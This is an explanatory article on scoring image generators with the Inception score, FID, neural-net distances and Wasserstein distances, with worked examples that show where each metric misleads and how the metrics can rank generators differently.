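# Evaluating image generators with FID, the Inception score, neural-net distances and Wasserstein distances

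## What does it mean to score an image generator?

An image generator is a neural network that turns random noise into images. To evaluate one, researchers compare a sample of its images with a set of real images and summarize the comparison as a single number. For most of the past decade, the two most widely reported scores have been the Inception score and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). The Inception score, introduced in 2016, is higher when a pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. FID, introduced in 2017, compares the features that such a classifier extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. Two other families of scores come from theory. A Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one distribution's mass must move to match the other. A neural-net distance is the largest difference in average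 output between real and generated images that any network in a fixed class can achieve.

These scores can rank the same two generators in opposite orders. Some of the disagreement comes from the details of each score, but some comes from how the problem is set up and would remain even with unlimited images and computing time.

### Two distributions, two piles of images

Real images follow a distribution $p$. For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, $p$ spreads probability over a space of 3,072 dimensions (three colour values per pixel), and nobody knows a formula for it. Researchers have only a finite collection of pictures, which they treat as independent draws from $p$. The generator $G$ takes a noise vector $z$ from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and outputs the image $G(z)$. The distribution of those outputs is $q$. Often $q$ has no usable formula either, but anyone with the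 network can draw as many samples from it as they like. A score is an estimate of how far $q$ is from $p$, based on a set of real images (the reference set) and a set of generated ones.

Generated images will not match real images one for one, so every score needs a rule about which differences count. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2018) reviewed more than 24 quantitative measures and found no consensus on which one to use.

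Scoring a generator is difficult partly because "close to the real distribution" covers several properties. Fidelity is how realistic the individual images are, and diversity is how much of the real data's variety the sample covers. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021), an update of the earlier review, gives these two as the common criteria. A generator that returns the same flawless portrait for every input has high fidelity and no diversity. A third property, generalisation, is whether the generator makes new images. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical "memory GAN" that stores the training images and returns them. Although it creates nothing new, it matches the training data in both fidelity and diversity and would score perfectly on both the Inception score and FID.

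Four datasets supply most of the real images in this literature. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CelebA has about 203,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and current work mostly uses it at 256 by 256 pixels.

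Researchers first tried these scores on generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs). Today's leading generators include diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up over many passes through a network, and one-step generators, which do comparable work in a single pass. Researchers still use the same scores to evaluate them. *CrossFlow* (2026) reports an FID of 1.62 on ImageNet for a one-step generator, against 2.27 and 2.06 for two diffusion-type models that take 250 steps. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) computes FID from 50,000 generated images, balanced across classes, with the ImageNet training set as reference. Some papers now report other measures alongside FID. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) notes that FID is an imperfect guide to perceived quality and adds precision, which measures fidelity, and recall,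 which measures coverage.

### How VAEs, GANs and WAEs learn

Each of the three older methods brings $q$ towards $p$ by lowering some measure of the gap between them, and the measures differ. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the two densities at the image $x$. The integral averages the logarithm of their ratio over real images. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. Lowering $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the same as raising the average log-likelihood of real images, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]$, because the divergence equals a term that does not depend on $q$ minus this average.

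**VAEs.** Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, found a way to push the likelihood up without computing it. A VAE has two networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a distribution $Q(z\mid x)$ over short codes $z$. The decoder takes a code and returns a distribution $q(x\mid z)$ over images, centred on $G(z)$. The codes have a fixed prior distribution $P_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. An exact value for $q(x)$ would require an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach for a neural decoder, but the encoder supplies a lower bound:

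$$\log q(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(z\mid x)}\big[\log q(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid x)\,\|\,P_Z\big)$$

Training raises the right-hand side, averaged over the training images. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder, it is minus the squared pixel error between $x$ and $G(z)$, up to constants. The second term pulls the codes of each image towards the prior. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence between $Q(z\mid x)$ and the true distribution of codes given the image, which is never negative. As Asperti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini (2021) point out in *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective*, generating a new image requires only the decoder, which is applied to a $z$ drawn from the prior.

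**GANs.** Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, did without a likelihood and set two networks against each other:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between updates that make $D$ better at telling real from generated and updates that make $G$ harder to catch. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Put that back into the formula and it becomes $-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

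$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

With an ideal discriminator, a GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Actual discriminators are networks of limited size that are updated once or a few times per generator update. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) warn in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the function a GAN optimises in practice can be very different from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The later Wasserstein GAN drops the logarithms from the objective, lets the discriminator output any real number, and limits how steeply that output can change (by weight clipping or a gradient penalty). These changes bring the objective close to a Wasserstein distance.

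**WAEs.** Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, also start from a Wasserstein distance but keep the encoder. In principle the distance calls for a search over all ways of pairing real images with generated ones. Their central theorem says that, for a decoder that maps each code to exactly one image, a search over encoders will do instead, provided that the codes of the whole dataset taken together follow the prior. They then relax that condition into a penalty:

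$$\min_{G}\,\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(z\mid x)}\big[c(x,G(z))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}_Z(Q_Z,P_Z)$$

The cost $c$ measures how far a reconstruction is from its original (squared pixel distance in the paper's experiments). $Q_Z$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, $\mathcal{D}_Z$ is some measure of how far $Q_Z$ is from the prior, and $\lambda>0$ weights the penalty.

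The WAE's formula looks much like the VAE's, but its penalty applies only to the codes as a whole, so the codes of different images can stay separate. A VAE pulls each image's codes towards the same prior, which makes the codes of different images overlap. When one code could have come from several images, the output with the least squared error is their average, and an average of several faces is blurry.

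Tolstikhin and colleagues propose two versions of $\mathcal{D}_Z$. WAE-GAN puts a small discriminator in the space of codes and trains it to tell draws from the prior from codes that the encoder produces:

$$\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}[\log D(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde z\sim Q_Z}[\log(1-D(\tilde z))]$$

This is the GAN game again, but the target is now a plain Gaussian in at most about a hundred dimensions instead of the distribution of natural images. WAE-MMD needs no second network. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

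$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_Z,Q_Z)=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(\tilde z,\tilde z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,\tilde z)]$$

with $z,z'$ drawn independently from the prior and $\tilde z,\tilde z'$ from the encoder's codes. The kernel $k$ is a similarity function, large when its two arguments are near each other. If the two groups of points have the same distribution, points are on average as similar across groups as within them, and the three terms cancel. For a suitable ("characteristic") kernel that is the only way to reach zero.

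The choice of kernel matters more than one might expect from the formula. With a Gaussian kernel, a code far from the prior has almost no similarity to it, so the gradient that should move the code back nearly vanishes. Tolstikhin and colleagues got markedly better results after switching to a heavier-tailed kernel, $C/(C+\|z-\tilde z\|^2)$. They also report that WAE-GAN sometimes matched the prior more closely than WAE-MMD, but its training was less stable.

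### Why not compare likelihoods?

Statisticians usually compare models of a distribution by the average log-likelihood they assign to real data held out from training. This is difficult for image generators because many of them don't provide an exact likelihood. GANs and WAEs with deterministic decoders have no formula for the density $q(x)$. A VAE gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the bound can be much tighter for one model than for another, so comparing bounds can rank two VAEs in the wrong order. Even when a model has an exact density, researchers need to add noise to the data first. Pixels take only 256 discrete values, and without noise a continuous density can concentrate on those values and reach an arbitrarily high likelihood.

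Early GAN papers used Parzen windows to estimate the missing density. They placed a small Gaussian on each of several thousand generated images, treated the sum of the Gaussians as $q$, and computed the log-likelihood of test images. Goodfellow and colleagues reported 225 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) for MNIST this way, and conceded that the method has high variance and works poorly in high dimensions. Theis and colleagues compared published Parzen scores for MNIST with two of their own. Real training images scored 243 nats, while random draws from 10,000 cluster centres of the training set scored 313. Parzen scores therefore cannot rank generators, since they can be higher for averages of training images than for the real images themselves.

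Suppose, though, that someone could compute every likelihood exactly. Theis and colleagues show that it would still reveal little about how the samples look, and their argument takes a few lines. Take a good model with density $p_1$ and mix it with white noise $q_1$, so that the noise supplies 99 per cent of the samples. For any image,

$$\log\big[0.01\,p_1(x)+0.99\,q_1(x)\big]\;\ge\;\log p_1(x)-\log 100$$

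Mixing a model's output with 99% noise lowers its log-likelihood by at most $\log 100$, about 4.61 nats per image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a generator that produces almost nothing but noise can still rank near the top. Mixing in copies of training images instead of noise makes any model, however bad, produce convincing pictures 99 times out of 100, with the same small limit on the loss in log-likelihood. A lookup table that stores training images and adds imperceptible noise produces excellent samples but has a very low likelihood on new data.

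This argument shows only what is possible, and since nobody trains such mixtures, ordinary models may behave better. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which likelihood did track how well samples fooled human observers, though only on small patches and only among models that had all been trained to minimise KL divergence. Nor do they conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. It is the right one for compression, and it also suits tasks such as filling in a missing part of a picture. There the static-ridden mixture performs nearly as well as its good component, because that component is by far the likelier source of an actual image. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, goes further and argues against maximum likelihood even as a training objective when the goal is realistic samples. Both papers weigh against using likelihood as a common yardstick.

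### One imperfect model, three answers

If likelihood is unsuitable, we need another measure, and in one sense the choice should not matter. KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and MMD (with a characteristic kernel) all reach their minimum when $q=p$, so they lead to the same generator given unlimited data and a family of models that contains the true distribution.

Theis and colleagues removed the second condition. They took data from a mixture of Gaussians, which formed several separate clusters of points, and modelled it with one isotropic Gaussian, a round blob with a centre and a width. No single blob can match the mixture exactly, so they computed the best fit under each of the three measures. The KL fit spread over all the clusters and put a lot of probability on the empty space between them. The MMD and JS fits described one cluster well but missed other parts of the data.

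A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the data form two equal clusters at −10 and 10, each with standard deviation 1. A wide model is a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 10, and a narrow model matches the right-hand cluster exactly. About half of the wide model's samples land between −7 and 7, where there are almost no data. The narrow model's samples all look right, but they leave out the left-hand cluster, which is half of the data.

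The wide model scores far better on KL divergence, with 1.6 nats against 99 for the narrow one. It is the best Gaussian available by this measure, since the KL fit copies the mean and variance of the data. The narrow model gives the left-hand cluster a density so near zero that the logarithm of $p/q$ becomes enormous. Jensen–Shannon divergence reverses the order, with 0.40 for the wide model and 0.22 for the narrow one. JS compares $p$ with the midpoint $m$, which always contains half of $p$, so $p/m$ can never exceed 2 and a missing cluster adds only a bounded amount. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is bounded too, because no two points can be more similar than identical. The KL and JS values are both exact, so the reversal is not a calculation error.

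Huszár connects this to how people judge samples. A viewer who inspects generated images one at a time notices the implausible ones but cannot notice what is missing. This way of judging is closer to the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages over generated images and grows when they land where real ones are rare. A model that minimises it tends to concentrate on the largest cluster. JS lies between the two directions, which is how Huszár explains why GAN samples look good. The explanation is plausible but not established, since it assumes an idealised viewer with an accurate sense of $p$.

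Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, put numbers on the effect. They extended GAN training to a whole family of divergences and, much as in the toy case, fitted one Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture under several of them. They then froze each fitted model and measured it by every divergence in turn. Three of the five give the picture (lower is better):

| Trained on | Measured by KL | Measured by reverse KL | Measured by JS |
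|---|---|---|---|
| KL | **0.281** | 0.342 | 0.131 |
| Reverse KL | 0.352 | **0.241** | 0.123 |
| JS | 0.287 | 0.276 | **0.121** |

In every column, the model trained on that column's measure scores best, and the same holds for the two divergences left out here. The ranking of the other models also changes between columns. The reverse-KL model comes last when measured by KL but beats the KL model when measured by JS.

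However, Nowozin and colleagues also point out that the differences between divergences appear only when the generator is not flexible enough to represent the data, and deep networks are very flexible. When they trained larger generators on 168,103 photographs of classrooms, three different divergences gave equally realistic samples. This evidence is thin because they showed only 16 images per model, which is enough to judge realism but far too few to reveal what a model leaves out.

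Generators have improved greatly since 2016, but there is still a gap between their images and real ones. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compares ImageNet generators using a distance that combines fourteen feature extractors, on a scale where real images score 1. The strongest generator already released scored about 2.05, and the paper's own scored 1.30. As long as such a gap remains, two sound measures can disagree about which generator is closer to real images.

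## What does the Inception score reward?

Computing the Inception score takes a set of generated images and a classifier, usually Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each image $x$ the classifier outputs a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for every label $y$. Averaging these probabilities over the sample gives $\bar\pi(y)$, roughly the share of the sample that falls under each label. The score compares the prediction for each image with the average prediction:

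$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)\big]\Big)$$

KL is the same divergence as before, but with a sum over labels instead of an integral. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

### Two entropies

The formula is easier to interpret once the divergence is written out:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)-\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\bar\pi(y)$$

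The entropy of a set of probabilities, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, measures how spread out they are. It is zero when one label has all the probability and $\log K$ when $K$ labels share it equally. The first sum above is minus the entropy of the image's own prediction. In the second sum, averaging over images turns $\pi(y\mid x)$ into $\bar\pi(y)$, which leaves the entropy of the average prediction. So

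$$\log\mathrm{IS}=H(\bar\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The first term is large when the sample covers many labels, and the second is small when each image clearly belongs to one of them. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) derives the score's range from this formula. The difference is at least zero because it is an average of KL divergences, and at most $\log K$ because that is the highest entropy $K$ probabilities can have. The score therefore lies between 1 and the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

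With two classes the calculation is short enough to do by hand (entropies in nats):

| Predictions in the sample | Entropy of the average | Average entropy per image | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 1.44 |
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% (1, 0), 10% (0, 1) | 0.325 | 0 | 1.38 |

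A generator stuck in one class scores 1, and so does one whose images the classifier rates as equally likely to belong to any class. The score is also insensitive to the true label proportions, which Lucic and colleagues list among its drawbacks. If 90% of the real images were cats and 10% were dogs, as in the last row, a generator with exactly those proportions could score at most 1.38, while one that wrongly produced as many dogs as cats could reach 2.

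### A substitute for human judges

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) because human judgements were hard to standardise. They had asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The results varied with the task setup and the workers' motivation, and workers who received feedback on their mistakes became much better at spotting flaws.

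To validate the score, Salimans and colleagues mixed real CIFAR-10 images with an equal number from their best GAN. Workers classified 78.7% of them correctly. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Images that the classifier labels confidently were somewhat harder for people to tell from real ones. But this test compares images from a single generator, and the score is mainly used to compare generators. For that use, they relied on their own impression of samples from several versions of their model, which they thought matched the scores well. Real images scored highest, and generators that had partly collapsed onto a few outputs scored low.

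"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" recommended computing the Inception score on at least 50,000 images, since it partly measures diversity. The paper called the score a "rough guide" for models trained on some other criterion and warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images altered to get a chosen response from a classifier.

### No real images in the formula

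The definition of the Inception score does not include the distribution of real images, $p$. Real images affect the score only indirectly, through the classifier's training. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) therefore rejects the score as a measure of how well a generator approximates $p$.

Barratt and Sharma illustrate the consequence in one dimension. Suppose the data come equally from two overlapping Gaussian classes centred at −1 and 1, and the classifier is optimal. Points become less ambiguous the farther they are from zero, so a generator can keep raising its score by moving its output outwards without limit, to where real data almost never occur. A uniform distribution from −100 to 100 scores higher than the true distribution because most of its points are far from the ambiguous region.

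### Diversity or fidelity?

Researchers disagree about which of the two properties the score measures. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, concluded that it mainly tracks diversity and found no reliable evidence that it tracks image quality. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, treated it as roughly a measure of fidelity.

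Zhou and colleagues simulated a set of points, each given its own label with complete certainty, and removed some at random. The score generally rose with the number of points left, so it does respond to missing classes. The simulation could not have shown any effect of quality, because every point had a perfectly certain label. Their evidence that the score does not measure quality comes from real CIFAR-10 images. Under the ImageNet classifier, the average label entropy is 2.14 for photographs of trucks and 3.80 for photographs of birds. Both are real, so the difference cannot reflect realism, and a generator could improve the half of the score that rewards low label entropy by making more trucks and fewer birds.

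Brock and colleagues instead scored BigGAN, a class-conditional generator, which takes the desired class as an input. If researchers request all 1,000 classes equally often and BigGAN produces images of the requested classes, the entropy of the classifier's average prediction is close to its maximum. Only the classifier's confidence in each image can then change the score much.

The Inception score does not reward variety within a class. If a generator stores one clear photograph for each of the 1,000 classes, its predicted labels can have maximum entropy over the sample and zero entropy for each image, which gives a perfect score of 1,000. Lucic and colleagues and Borji both give this example. The score does penalise a generator that makes only dogs, because its images cover too few classes.

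BigGAN's "truncation trick" exploits this gap. Brock and colleagues redrew any value in the generator's noise vector above a chosen threshold, which kept the inputs near the centre of the Gaussian. Lowering the threshold improved individual images but reduced variety, and the Inception score kept rising. FID improved at first, then deteriorated sharply as variety disappeared.

### How much depends on the classifier

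Two networks can classify photographs about equally well and still give different Inception scores. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with three versions of Inception, whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged only from 75.6% to 77.7%, and got 9.74, 10.85 and 11.24. Seven leading CIFAR-10 generators of 2016 and 2017, listed by Zhou and colleagues, scored between 7.72 and 8.91. Switching classifiers could therefore change a score by more than the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring of those generators.

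The problem persists in current work. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) evaluates two diffusion models that come with different Inception code, and uses the scores mainly for comparisons within each model. Image size also affects the score. In *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020), real ImageNet photographs score 59.1 at 64 by 64 pixels and 225.9 at 256 by 256.

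The way researchers average scores causes a smaller discrepancy. They usually split 50,000 images into ten groups, score each group separately and take the mean. With 1,000 classes, each group has only about five images per class, too few for a good estimate of $\bar\pi$. Smaller groups also lower the score, because each image makes up more of the average it is compared with. A group of one image always scores 1. Barratt and Sharma obtained 9.91 with a single group and 9.81 with twenty. They propose estimating $\bar\pi$ once from all the images and dropping the exponential, so that the grouping no longer affects the mean.

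Their more serious objection is about datasets other than ImageNet. Among the ten labels that Inception-v3 predicts most often for CIFAR-10 are "milk can" and "fox squirrel", neither of which is a CIFAR-10 class. ImageNet also splits "cat" into several breeds, so the prediction for even a clear picture of a cat can be spread over several labels. The average label entropy is 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 images and 6.51 for random pixels, so by this measure real CIFAR-10 images are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs.

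The Inception score also works poorly for faces, since ImageNet has no class for them. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports a score of 3.29 for real CelebA photographs and 2.58 for a set of severely broken generated faces. The other generated sets in that test scored 2.13 or lower.

One remedy is to train a classifier on the dataset being evaluated. Zhou and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, and 99.6% of the real images then had a label entropy below 0.05. Their AM score adds the average entropy per image to the KL divergence between the label proportions of the training data and those of the sample. Lower is better, and the score no longer penalizes a generator for matching the true proportions. It still cannot detect a generator that repeats one image per class.

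### Near-perfect scores for noise

Barratt and Sharma also tested the warning about adversarial examples. They started from an image of random pixels and picked a target class $j$. The gradient of the classifier's output shows how each pixel should change to make that class more probable, and they took 100 small steps in that direction:

$$x\leftarrow x+0.001\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\pi(j\mid x)\big)$$

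They then repeated the procedure for the rest of the 1,000 classes. The resulting images still looked like noise and scored 986 out of 1,000. When they started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the altered images scored 900 and looked no more natural than the originals. The best published generators for that dataset scored around 10 or lower at the time.

The experiment shows only that images can score highly without being realistic, since nobody submits such images as a generator's output. Barratt and Sharma suspected that a milder version of the same effect occurs in ordinary research. Many papers used the score to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, and repeated selection could favour images that suit the classifier. They expected the effect to become significant only over a long time and did not measure it.

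### Scores above those of real photographs

Most of these objections were public by 2018, yet papers on ImageNet generators still report the score. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) lists it next to FID, precision and recall. One reason is that the classifier and the dataset at least have the same classes. The other is continuity with earlier papers. Brock and colleagues used the score in 2018 partly "to enable comparison against previous work", and Yang, Geng and colleagues give much the same reason in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026).

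Yang and colleagues scored many recent generators with the same code at 256 by 256 pixels. Real validation photographs scored 232.2, and the established generators scored between about 257 and 319. *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) reports a similar range, from about 246 to 322. A generator that reproduced the real distribution exactly would score about the same as the photographs, so these higher scores are a sign of a mismatch.

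If the labels are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, as they roughly should be for a class-conditional generator, the decomposition gives an average label entropy of $\log(1000/232)$, or 1.46 nats per image, for a score of 232, and 1.14 nats for a score of 319. Under this assumption, the generated images are easier to classify than real photographs. One possible cause is that real photographs include cluttered scenes, odd angles and half-hidden objects, and a generator can raise its score by avoiding them. Another is that Inception-v3 learned from the same training photographs as the generators, so it may classify images that resemble them more confidently than validation photographs.

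Much of the increase is deliberate, because most diffusion models use a technique called guidance. In the original version, a classifier steers generation so that the model samples approximately from

$$\tilde q(x\mid c)\;\propto\;q(x\mid c)\,P(c\mid x)^w$$

where $c$ is the requested class, $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives it, and $w$ sets the strength. Images that are easy to classify become more common. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observe that the Inception score rewards exactly this "by design", and that the gain comes at the expense of diversity.

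They also asked whether guidance works only by fooling the classifier, as Barratt and Sharma's noise images do. They tested this by removing the classifier. Instead, the diffusion model makes two predictions at each step, one with the class and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. The trade-off between Inception score and FID was much the same, so fooling a classifier cannot be the whole explanation. Strong guidance can produce a high Inception score but a poor FID. *Improved DDIM Sampling with Moment Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) reports Inception scores of around 355 with strong guidance, but the best FID at that setting was 15.73, far worse than with weaker guidance.

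Yang and colleagues obtained an even higher score by fine-tuning a one-step generator to match real images in the features of SigLIP, a network trained on images and text. The generator's Inception score rose from 254.6 to 399.4 and its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, but they judged that the objects in its images had better structure. A very high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse images, but it is poor evidence of better ones. Among the established generators, PixNerd-XL had a higher Inception score than RAE-XL (318.8 against 261.0) but a worse FID (2.10 against 1.16). The generator that did best against real photographs in their preference study had an Inception score of 310.1, and people still chose the photographs more often.

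## What does the Fréchet Inception distance compute?

FID uses the same network as the Inception score, but it ignores the network's labels and uses real images directly in its formula. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to evaluate a new way of training GANs, with separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator.

### From two sets of images to one number

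The computation has four steps:

1. Resize every image, real or generated, to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
2. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer, just before the layer that assigns labels. These are the image's features.
3. For each set, compute the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
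4. Put the results for the real images ($\mu_r,\Sigma_r$) and the generated ones ($\mu_g,\Sigma_g$) into the formula

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The square root of a matrix is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself.

Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as the reference set and compared it with 50,000 generated images. After the third step, the calculation uses only each set's 2,048 averages and about 2.1 million variances and covariances, so any two sets with the same values for these have an FID of zero.

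Two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Heusel and colleagues took polynomials of the features as their family and stopped at degree two "for practical reasons", which leaves only the mean and the covariance. They treated the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest assumptions. They did not show that Inception features follow a Gaussian.

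### What the two terms measure

The mean term, $\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2$, is the squared distance between the average real and average generated feature vectors. It would be a poor score by itself, because a generator could bring it to zero by always returning one image whose features equal the real average. The covariance term penalizes this, because $\Sigma_g$ is then zero and the term equals $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r$, the total variance of the real features.

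FID also penalises a generator that stores one photograph per ImageNet class, even though such a generator gets a perfect Inception score. The generator's 1,000 feature vectors vary in at most 999 independent directions, while the features of a large set of real photographs vary in all 2,048. The two covariance matrices therefore cannot match.

When the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the covariance term is easy to read: take the difference between the two standard deviations for each feature, square it, and add up the results. Correlations matter too. Suppose there are only two features, both with variance 1 in both sets, and their correlation is 0.6 in the real images and −0.6 in the generated ones. Looked at one at a time, the features show no difference in mean or variance. Along the two diagonals, however, the real variances are 1.6 and 0.4 and the generated ones are 0.4 and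 1.6, so the covariance term is

$$2\big(\sqrt{1.6}-\sqrt{0.4}\big)^2=0.8$$

### Moving one Gaussian onto another

The formula is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians. To compute that distance, pair the points of one distribution with the points of the other so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Let $X$ be a real feature vector and $Y$ its generated partner. Expanding the square gives

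$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Psi$$

where $\Psi$ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and those of $Y$. The choice of partners affects only $\Psi$, so the best pairing makes $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Psi$ as large as possible. There is a limit, because no combination of the coordinates of $X$ and $Y$ can have a negative variance. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, solved this problem and found that the largest possible value is

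$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}$$

The matrix in brackets has the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$, so their square roots have the same trace and the result is the FID formula. For Gaussians, some joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ attains this value, so the formula is exact.

The best pairing is a linear map. It sends each real feature vector $x$ to

$$T(x)=\mu_g+A(x-\mu_r)$$

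where $A$ is a symmetric matrix that stretches or shrinks the real cloud of points until its covariance is $\Sigma_g$. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) derives this map for distributions with mean zero.

In one dimension the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and another with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the mean term is 1 and the covariance term is $(1-2)^2=1$, for a total of 2. The optimal transport map from the first Gaussian to the second gives the same answer. It sends $x$ to $1+2x$, so each point moves by $1+x$, and the average of $(1+x)^2$ over the first Gaussian is $1+1=2$.

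Published FIDs are this squared distance, with no square root taken. If two sets differ only in their means, doubling the gap between them therefore quadruples the FID. The FID can also violate the triangle inequality. Three Gaussians with equal variances and means of 0, 1 and 2 have an FID of 1 between neighbours but 4 between the outer two.

### Where the name comes from

Two different distances are named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and Wu (2026) traces both in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. The older one, from Fréchet's 1906 doctoral thesis, measures the distance between two curves. It is usually illustrated by a person walking along one curve and a dog walking along the other, with neither turning back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish.

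FID takes its name from Fréchet's 1957 paper on the distance between two probability distributions. Fréchet started from Paul Lévy's proposal to define this distance as the smallest value of some overall measure of the difference between two random numbers, over all joint distributions that leave their separate distributions unchanged. Fréchet used the root-mean-square difference as the measure and obtained the one-dimensional formula above (with a square root) for normal distributions. He noted that the formula also holds for pairs of uniform distributions.

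*The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* (Dowson and Landau, 1982) extended the formula to any number of dimensions and gave it the name that Heusel and colleagues later adopted. Olkin and Pukelsheim were working on the same problem and learned of Dowson and Landau's paper only when their own was in proof. "Wasserstein-2 distance" is now the more common name for the general quantity. Wu considers either name defensible for FID and attributes the choice to lineage and convention.

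### What a value of zero does not prove

A fair coin toss, recorded as −1 for tails and +1 for heads, has mean 0 and variance 1. The standard Gaussian has the same mean and variance, so the Fréchet formula gives a distance of 0 between them, even though the coin toss has only two possible values and the Gaussian is continuous.

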